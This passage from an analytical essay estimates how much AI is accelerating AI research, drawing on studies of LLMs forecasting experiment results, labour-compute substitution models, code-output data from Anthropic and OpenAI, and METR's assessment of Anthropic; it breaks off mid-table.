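Later studies reached similar results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A specially trained small model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), models compared 18,438 pairs of machine-learning solutions using their code and data descriptions, and beat guessing by more than ten percentage points.

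*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for the model of filtering. Three AI models proposed and carried out 288 changes to solutions for eight data-science competitions. Five models then predicted the new score from the task, the existing code, the idea and the change to the code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49 (a correlation of 0.7) and correctly predicted the direction of the change in score for 82% of ideas.

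Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the quality of ideas, and the highest score among many ideas is three standard deviations above the average. The idea with that score is on average 2.1 standard deviations better than the average idea, while the best idea is about three standard deviations better. Picking the top-ranked idea therefore brings about 70% of the gain from picking the best one.

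Results from pairwise comparisons can be converted to R, the correlation between the filter's scores and the outcomes. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal and the pairs are chosen at random, the filter ranks a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(R)/π of the pairs correctly.

| Who or what predicted | Pairs in the right order | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts, 45 pairs (Wen and colleagues) | 48.9% | about 0 |
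| Trained GPT-4.1, same 45 pairs | 64.4% | 0.44 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 0.41 |
| Trained GPT-4.1, all 1,585 pairs | 77% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 without training (Mule and colleagues) | 61.1% | 0.34 |
| Small trained model (Mule and colleagues) | 77.1% | 0.75 |

These correlations are rough, and some are probably too high. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose results were at least 0.8 standard deviations apart, which makes the pairs easier to order. Even so, a correlation of 0.4 would give the team with 1,000 ideas and 50 tests about 2.7 successes instead of 0.5.

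There are several reasons not to apply the 0.7 from Bansal and colleagues to frontier research. In half of all cases, they asked for ideas that would lower the score, in order to get a wide spread of outcomes, and ideas that were all meant to work are probably harder to rank. The experiments took at most 15 minutes each. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks, with GPT-6 Astra's R² ranging from 0.02 to 0.81. Every model underestimated large changes, although this doesn't change the ranking if it affects all ideas equally.

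The success rate was also far above 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 88% of its attempts to improve a score, GPT-6 Astra in 62% and Kimi K3 in 52%. So for small changes to a working program, AI often needs no filter to find something that helps. A filter is more useful for finding the rare idea that helps a lot.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign that AI models favour their own ideas, a bias that would make an AI a bad choice for both generating and filtering ideas. Models rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models did, after adjusting for how optimistic each model's ratings were in general.

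### Using predictions to run fewer experiments

Some systems already use such predictions to run fewer tests. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model predicts what a program would print, including error messages, and the agent runs the program only when the prediction is uncertain. This raised average performance by up to 22.1% with fewer runs.

A filter can also work while a test is under way. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave language models the first 20% of each training run in a set and had them choose which run to continue. For runs that train a model from scratch, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts led to nearly the best final result with 34% to 43% less compute than continuing the runs that were ahead. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than continuing the runs that were ahead.

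Results from past tests improve the filter. In the same study, a model's errors fell by 39% when it could look up results from a database of 1,726 earlier runs. Agrawal and colleagues anticipated this effect and noted that an unpromising candidate can be worth testing for the data it provides. A company that has run many experiments may therefore get more out of the same AI than a newcomer.

Predicting results is only part of choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the experiments that models and human experts chose in eight research problems. The model or expert described the experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out. Each attempt had 40 hours on one processor. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the computing time needed to reach the same score, and an attempt cost about a thirtieth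 as much.

Opus 5.5 achieved this without knowing the results in advance. When Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Thinking for longer may help. A version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning while experiments ran was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, though the uncertainty interval includes no improvement. The version that kept reasoning often wrote down predictions before an experiment and conditions for stopping it early.

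Choosing the next experiment no longer seems to require a human expert when the problem is well defined and can be scored quickly and reliably. This makes the capacity to run experiments, which in AI research is mostly computing power, more valuable.

There is much less evidence outside such problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts could see the scoring method, so 0.54 understates how the model would compare with them on equal terms. Models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

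TasteVal also gives every participant the problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving. futureecon and Iyer regard this kind of judgement as the main remaining bottleneck in research. The benchmark shows little about original ideas either. None of 540 final submissions from the models contained a component that was new to the literature, and the same was true of the human experts' submissions.

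## Experiments, computing power and waiting time

In the 100-hour project, the engineer spends 15 hours setting up and watching runs. The runs themselves may take several days, and an engineer who codes ten times faster still has to wait for them. Research compute, the computing power used for experiments rather than the final training run, is also scarce.

Three limits on experiments are easily confused: the hardware can hold only so many at once, each takes time to run, and researchers often need to see one result before they can design the next test. More machines allow more experiments at once and faster machines shorten each one, but researchers still have to wait for any result they need to design the next test.

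### Ten researchers and ten machines

Suppose a team has ten researchers, each working on one project at a time, and ten machines that each run one experiment at a time. A project takes six rounds. In each round, the researcher spends 2 days designing an experiment and analysing the result, and the experiment runs for 3 days.

| What changes | Days per project | Projects per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
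| Nothing | 30 | 10 |
| Researchers work ten times faster | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| Ten times as many researchers | 30 or more | 16.7 at most |
| Ten times as many machines | 30 | 10 |
| Machines run twice as fast | 21 | 14.3 |
| Ten times as many researchers and machines | 30 | 100 |

Researchers who work ten times faster finish each project 1.56 times faster. This is the same speedup as from faster coding in the 100-hour project, because the researcher's work again takes up 40% of the time. Even if that work took no time, the six runs would still take 18 days.

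Hiring more researchers doesn't shorten a project, and the researchers soon occupy all the machines. Extra machines alone don't raise output, since ten researchers never use more than ten machines. Adding both raises output tenfold, so researchers and machines are complements by Milgrom and Roberts's definition.

The original ten researchers could also keep the machines fully occupied without any AI, by starting another project while an experiment runs. They have enough hours for 25 projects every 30 days, but the machines can handle only 16.7. Faster work could then shorten individual projects without increasing the number completed.

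A team can avoid some of the waiting by running experiments before it knows whether it will need them. If each result points to one of two follow-ups, the team can run an experiment and both follow-ups at the same time. It then completes two rounds in 5 days, so the project takes 15 days instead of 30 but needs 9 runs instead of 6. Running all six rounds at once would take 63 runs. Nelson (1959) modelled a similar choice in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND study for the US Air Force. RAND's research had suggested that parallel projects can be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. By the same logic, an AI company might run many small experiments in parallel but would hesitate to start two large training runs when it needs only one.

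### More researchers or faster researchers

The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the gain from adding researchers depends on whether they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them simultaneously and combine the results. A factory with twice as many workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many robots, because it can do the same thing twice. But twice as many researchers won't necessarily produce twice as much useful research, because a second copy of the same paper adds nothing.

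The usual growth models allow for some duplication. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, the rate of progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ, and a λ below 1 means that parallel efforts partly repeat each other. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as much effort makes progress ten times faster. But a million times as much makes it a thousand times faster, and there is no upper limit on how fast progress can get.

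Trammell finds the lack of a limit implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. In his model, effective research effort is therefore the smaller of the effort available and the effort that people currently know how to divide up and coordinate. Better tools raise the second amount. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test many changes in parallel, and Anthropic's agent teams let more AI agents work usefully on one project.

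AI research faces two obstacles of this kind. First, some calculations in every training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips therefore allow more runs at once, but shortening a run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Second, the researchers' work is hard to divide. A million AI researchers are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together.

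New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything existing copies know, and can share code and experiment logs without a training period. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time rise in the number of researchers who can work together productively. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and he suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with just one Einstein and one Bohr.

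Making researchers faster, rather than adding more of them, avoids much of the coordination problem. One researcher who thinks ten times faster knows every earlier result before taking the next step, while ten researchers working at once don't know what the others are about to find. The faster researcher still has to wait for experiments to finish, just as the ten do.

Nobody has measured where the limit lies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing how much they achieve in a fixed period. He believes a shortage of researchers usually mattered more in the past than difficulty in coordinating them. The limit might therefore have little effect until AI makes researchers extremely plentiful.

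### A rule of thumb

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research combines labour and compute in a simple formula:

acceleration = (labour gain)^0.55 × (compute gain)^0.45.

If researchers become ten times more productive while staff numbers and compute stay fixed, the search for better algorithms goes about 3.5 times faster. The formula behind this figure leaves out the gain from larger training runs.

Because the exponents add up to 1, ten times the labour with ten times the compute makes progress ten times faster. This ignores the disadvantage of having more machines instead of faster ones, which Greenblatt thinks matters little in practice. The formula gives the rate of progress at one moment and does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

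Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement rather than statistical estimation. He considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. A tenfold labour gain makes progress five times as fast under the first pair and twice as fast under the second. He uses the formula for gains below about 30-fold and warns that it might fail badly for larger ones.

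By this formula, small labour gains have little effect on the pace of algorithmic progress. According to *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), AI was making engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster in April, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. Even if all research labour had become 1.6 times faster, algorithmic progress would be only 1.3 times faster by the formula.

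Compute usually grows too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's research compute grew at that rate while its labour became ten times more productive, its search for algorithms would be about 6 times faster after a year.

Greenblatt's formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution σ between labour and compute is 1. He thinks this is closer to the truth than strong complementarity, but he isn't certain. To see what other values would imply, we can use 0.55 and 0.45 as the weights in the earlier formula for fixed hours, with compute in place of the task that doesn't get faster:

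| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | no limit |

For a tenfold gain, lowering σ from 1 to 0.8 affects the acceleration less than varying the exponents within Greenblatt's range. For a hundredfold gain, the same change in σ roughly halves the acceleration. At σ = 0.5, compute limits the acceleration to 2.2 however much labour there is.

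Greenblatt and Lifland argue against such a low limit in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a company with as much compute as today's AI companies but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast AI researchers to make much more. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) likewise think that progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

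But a large loss in one direction doesn't guarantee a large gain in the other. At σ = 0.5, a company with a tenth of the labour would progress at 17% of the current rate, while ten times the labour would only double the rate. The argument works if today's companies are far from the point where extra labour stops helping. They may be close to it, and not by coincidence, because they decide how much to spend on people and on compute. If the two are strong complements, a sensible company would avoid having a large surplus of either.

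### What four companies' spending implies

The only direct estimates of σ come from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). The paper uses 27 company-years of data, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

Their method relies on the fact that computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that keeps its costs down will respond by using more compute per employee, and the size of the response reveals σ. If K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute, then

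ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant.

This is the earlier relation c/r = s^σ in logarithms, with relative prices in place of the speedup. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then consider that useful experiments may have to grow along with the models, because a technique that works in a small model might fail in one a thousand times larger. They therefore measure the input to research as the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. The estimate of σ becomes −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

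A hypothetical example shows how the same records can support both conclusions. Over several years, a company doubles its staff at constant wages while the price of compute falls to a tenth of its original level. The company buys 200 times as much research compute, and its training runs also become 200 times larger.

| | Counting compute | Counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per employee | 100 times as much | Half as many |
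| Price relative to wages | A tenth | 20 times as high |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.23 |

Either way, the company spends 20 times as much on compute and only twice as much on staff. If compute is the input that matters, the company has shifted its budget towards an input that got cheaper, which suggests it can easily replace labour with compute. If experiments are the input that matters, it has shifted its budget towards one that got more expensive, which suggests it can't do without them.

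The statistics don't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely. This evidence is weaker because they had no separate data on research compute and had to assume that it was always a third of each company's training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so the second estimate could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

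The one-third figure is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, so the ratio of experiment to training compute would be nine to one instead of one to three. If the true ratio stayed constant over the decade, using the wrong one would change only the constant in the equation and would not bias either estimate of σ. But if experiments took a growing or shrinking share of compute, both estimates could be wrong.

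The headcount and wage data are also rough, since the headcounts include staff who don't do research and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu report that their results are qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but when they calculate compute prices differently, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. That is compatible with the σ of 1 in Greenblatt's formula, and far from strong substitution. The second version gives estimates between −0.77 and 0.13 in all the checks.

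More years of similar data would probably not help much, since most of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training runs over time. Records of the size of each experiment would be more useful. If companies kept finding good ideas with small experiments while their final training runs grew, experiments would not have to grow at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues list spending on experiments among the data they would like companies to publish. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

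*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties AI progress closely to compute. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. As a test, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that those trained with more compute can do longer tasks, as the theory predicts. But models in one family share much the same algorithms, so the comparison provides little evidence about how many experiments it takes to find better algorithms.

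### Getting more from the same machines

Researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing better experiments. The best evidence is Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. In Greenblatt's formula, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient has the same effect as having 2.3 times the compute, which makes progress about 1.45 times faster. This counts the gain twice if better choices are already included in the labour gain. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments ran on a single processor, so they don't show that AI can choose equally well among experiments near the frontier.

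Another way to save compute is to test ideas on a small scale and extrapolate. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version, but only as a fixed multiplier, which doesn't affect σ. For labour to make up for a shortage of compute over time, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite work in which extrapolation from very small scales already succeeds, and think further research could plausibly improve it.

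There is also evidence that small tests miss much of the benefit of new methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress has made initial model training about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times at frontier scale. Over three years, these gains compound to a factor of 3.4 at small scale and nearly 16 at the frontier. A company that judged new methods only by their results in small models would have underestimated many of the best ones, unless it knew how to correct for scale.

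More efficient code lets the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose improvements cut a language model's training time by 1%. Larger savings are possible, but some kinds have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that if low-level code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling effective compute would make progress 1.37 times as fast.

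More efficient code helps less if experiments have to grow along with frontier models. A company that uses the efficiency gain to train a larger final model will also need larger experiments, so it can run no more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu make this point about algorithmic improvements in general. The company could run more experiments only if it limited the growth of its final training runs.

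The final training run can also take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. If each generation of models needed a new three-month run and could not start until the last had finished, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however quickly its researchers worked. If training efficiency tripled each year, one of the lower estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, a model that took three months to train could be matched a year later by a one-month run on the same hardware. Companies have tended to train larger models instead of shortening their runs.

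They can also keep improving a model after its initial training, without starting again. *My picture of the present in AI* says that progress in 2025 was concentrated in skills that reinforcement learning improves easily, which suggests that post-training can produce some progress. But the same post predicted that the next generation of models would gain substantially from larger or better initial training, especially in skills where reinforcement learning helps less. Chan, Winter and colleagues think it is unclear how much either post-training or more efficient training can ease the limit.

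The most direct evidence on whether compute is holding back research comes from METR's November report on Anthropic, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments or training would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months, and it was confident that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. However, METR has little confidence in its current view of the bottlenecks because that view changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them.

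Even if METR is right about the next year, labour and compute could still be strong complements. At σ = 0, faster labour raises output only while labour is the scarcer input. A company could therefore double its rate of progress without any sign of a compute bottleneck and run into one soon afterwards.

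## What records from AI companies show

Anthropic's staff reported in October that AI made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before. To explain that gap, we need to know how AI affects single tasks, a researcher's whole output and the company as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some records at each level.

### Coding, experiments and choosing the next step

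According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The amount of code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If a fifth of the code didn't come from Claude, that fifth alone would be 1.6 times as much as engineers used to write in total, yet one Anthropic employee had written no code for about five months. Anthropic explains that its records don't include all of Claude's work and that the remaining fifth includes automatically generated files. Claude's share of lines is also a poor guide to speed, because it could be 80% even if engineers using Claude produced the same amount of code in the same time as before.

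Claude does very well at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speedup of real training, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

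Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Opus 4.5 had scored 51% five months earlier. But the test included only choices with room for improvement. In 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An AI that overruled researchers at every step would therefore spoil many good decisions, unless someone could tell the two kinds of moment apart in advance.

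In April, Anthropic also published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, so the tasks before and after the automated ones still mattered a lot.

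OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use agents than about how much they gain from them. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. These figures don't show how much more productive the staff became, because an agent can run for hours on work that fails or is of little use. Researchers also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

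OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of tasks. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. This fraction may understate AI's contribution to planning, because a decision about which project to stop may take one paragraph, while the code for the project that continues takes thousands of lines.

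As OpenAI's researchers got more technical help from AI, posts fell in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for support, and one team stopped holding office hours for lack of demand. AI saves time here for both the researcher who would have waited for an answer and the colleague who would have given it. Estimates based only on the researcher's hours would leave out the time saved for the colleague.

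Researchers at OpenAI are running more experiments as well, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August. However, the company's compute had also grown a lot since 2025, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how much of the increase in experiments came from agents.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Kwa calculates the researcher uplift implied by an eightfold rise in code if each new line is as good as an old one. He assumes that coding used to take half a researcher's time, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that researchers divide their hours to get the most done. If σ between coding and other work is 1, they still spend half their time coding and do the same amount of other work as before, so uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

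The answer hardly depends on σ, because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, which already reflects how they shifted their hours between tasks. The earlier calculation, which started from a given speedup in coding, depended heavily on σ.

| σ | Coding speedup needed | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
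| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

At a low σ, extra code is worth little, so researchers would move out of coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require an enormous speedup in coding, which would free a lot of time for other work. At a high σ, extra code is worth more, but a fairly small speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise because many researchers would move into coding.

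The two effects nearly cancel at 8, which is partly luck. Write m for the natural logarithm of the rise in code output, a for coding's original time share, and ε for σ − 1. For small ε, the uplift formula becomes

ln U ≈ a·ln s + ε·a(1 − a)·(ln s)²/2,

and the formula for code output gives

ln s ≈ m − ε·(1 − a)·m.

Putting the second into the first gives

ln U ≈ a·m + ε·a(1 − a)·(m²/2 − m).

The last bracket is zero when m is 2, which means code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. For an eightfold rise, the bracket is only 0.08. If code output had risen 2.5 times instead, each unit of σ would change uplift by roughly 12%, which is still modest.

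The share of time spent on coding matters far more. If coding took 40% of the original working time, as in the 100-hour project, eight times the code implies an uplift of 2.3. If it took 30%, the implied uplift is 1.9, and it stays below 2 for any share below a third. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about the share and that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Kwa's calculation also gives a lower limit on σ. A σ of 0 is impossible because code output could then have at most doubled. At a σ of 0.3, coding would take 3.5% of time, which Kwa finds implausibly low. He thinks the true speedup is below 23x and the true share of time spent on coding is above 17%, which implies that σ is at least 0.5 and rules out strong complementarity between coding and the rest of research.

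That conclusion is less certain than the uplift estimate. Anthropic hasn't published how its researchers divide their time, and the share spent on coding depends on what counts as coding. The employee who had not written code for five months spends no time coding if that means writing code by hand, but may spend most of the day directing agents and reading their output. The limit also assumes that people divide their time well. If they write more code than is useful, the extra code makes σ look higher than it is.

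### How much of the extra code counts

With a time share of one half, uplift would be below 2 only if the amount of useful code had risen less than fourfold. For that to be the case, at least half of the code Anthropic now merges would have to be useless. This could be nearly true for several reasons.

AI tends to write more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial in early 2025, ten developers' finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa takes a central value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, and this cuts the rise in code output from 8 to 4.4. Wordiness probably can't explain the recent growth, though. Code per person went from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter, and most of the code was already written by AI at the start of that period. (If researchers no longer have time to read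 their code, it might still be getting longer.)

Kwa also accounts for the smaller speedup on high-stakes code by assuming it is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If the two kinds of code used to take equal time, an eightfold rise in lines means that low-stakes code became about 23 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.5. Uplift ranges from 2.3 to 2.7 across the mixes of the two kinds that he finds plausible. Adjusting for wordiness as well lowers the range to 1.8 to 2.1.

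AI also writes code that nobody would have written by hand. Anthropic reports that in April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But the company had left the errors alone until fixing them took little effort, so it presumably didn't think the fixes were worth four years of a person's work.

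Kwa finds a lower bound on the value of such code. Most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25-fold on it and still choose to spend time on it, so it should be worth at least 4% as much as the code they would otherwise write by hand. This bound is too low to be very reassuring. If five of every eight lines were worth only 4% as much, the eightfold rise in code would be equivalent to a 3.2-fold rise, and uplift would be 1.8.

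A Redwood Research post made a similar argument in October 2025, guessing that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to generate lots of low-value code. Such code can be well written and work perfectly, so the argument doesn't imply that the quality of code at Anthropic dropped sharply, although one reader objected that it did. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as theirs, but that doesn't show how much of it they needed.

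People may also misjudge their time, or write code because they enjoy it. Kwa expects this problem to worsen as uplift rises, while wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his estimate too much because of one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and another factor of two comes from code with very little value, Rush estimates that real code output is up only about 2.5 times. Uplift would then be about 1.6. Rush also questions which group the figures describe, a doubt that seems at least as serious as the others. Anthropic's number covers everyone who contributes code, including product staff. If most of the gain went to product staff, research would have sped up less.

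The eightfold rise is also an average, so Kwa's estimate is slightly too high if some people gained much more than others. Suppose half of all contributors write twice as much code as before and the other half write 14 times as much. The average rise is still eightfold, but the average uplift is 2.6 instead of 2.8. Use of agents is uneven at OpenAI, where the median researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000 worth.

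Other considerations raise the estimate. For example, if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's overall best guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. His argument is better support for a rough figure, around 2 or somewhat higher, than for a more precise one, because Rush's discounts are not extreme.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent gave a higher figure, estimating that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Code output that quarter was 5.8 times its old level, which by Kwa's method gives an uplift of 2.4 from coding. To reach 4, all other work would also have had to be about 2.8 times faster. That is possible, but it would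 be a large speedup for work that includes meetings and waiting for results.

Such polls have a poor record as evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had not made clear what it meant by the fourfold claim, and that almost nothing about the method was public.

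### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in different kinds of training, surveys by team and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

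The central estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Thezvi quotes the report as giving a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold acceleration. METR judges overall that models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

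Estimates like this depend on where one puts the break in the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an earlier calculation by Anthropic, made when Mythos Preview was its newest model. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure was not very reliable, because it relied on a jump between two models released two months apart. METR had more data, because it could include models that Anthropic had finished but not released. Without those models, Anthropic estimated a factor of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae.

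METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers this estimate very uncertain. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would, by that estimate, have raised it to about 1.7. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and rarely by completing projects on its own, so most of the gain so far seems to come from augmented tasks.

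METR had not expected to find so much acceleration. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, gives the reasoning. Progress gets harder over time and depends on growing compute, so a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. Training compute had not grown unusually fast, which leaves AI's contribution to research labour as the obvious candidate. No experiment supports this conclusion, which is inferred from what else could have caused the acceleration.

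The index could overstate or understate progress. It covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, and automated research should work best on such tasks, so broader abilities may have improved less. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

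METR saw no evidence that compute, data or the supply of better algorithms would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this assessment.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used that right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too, and accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping other companies has some force, since a list of what worked at Anthropic would be useful to any competitor.

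Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and found that the report understated the acceleration overall.

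### From 12 to 1.9

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack and from interviews. It is the average among people using the company's most capable internal model, and it is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. People put little effort into answering the polls, which is another reason METR considers them very weak evidence. Even so, METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

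A rough calculation shows how that could be. It starts by taking the staff at their word.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Researcher uplift, according to staff in October | 12 |
| Speed of the search for better algorithms, with the same compute | 3.9 |
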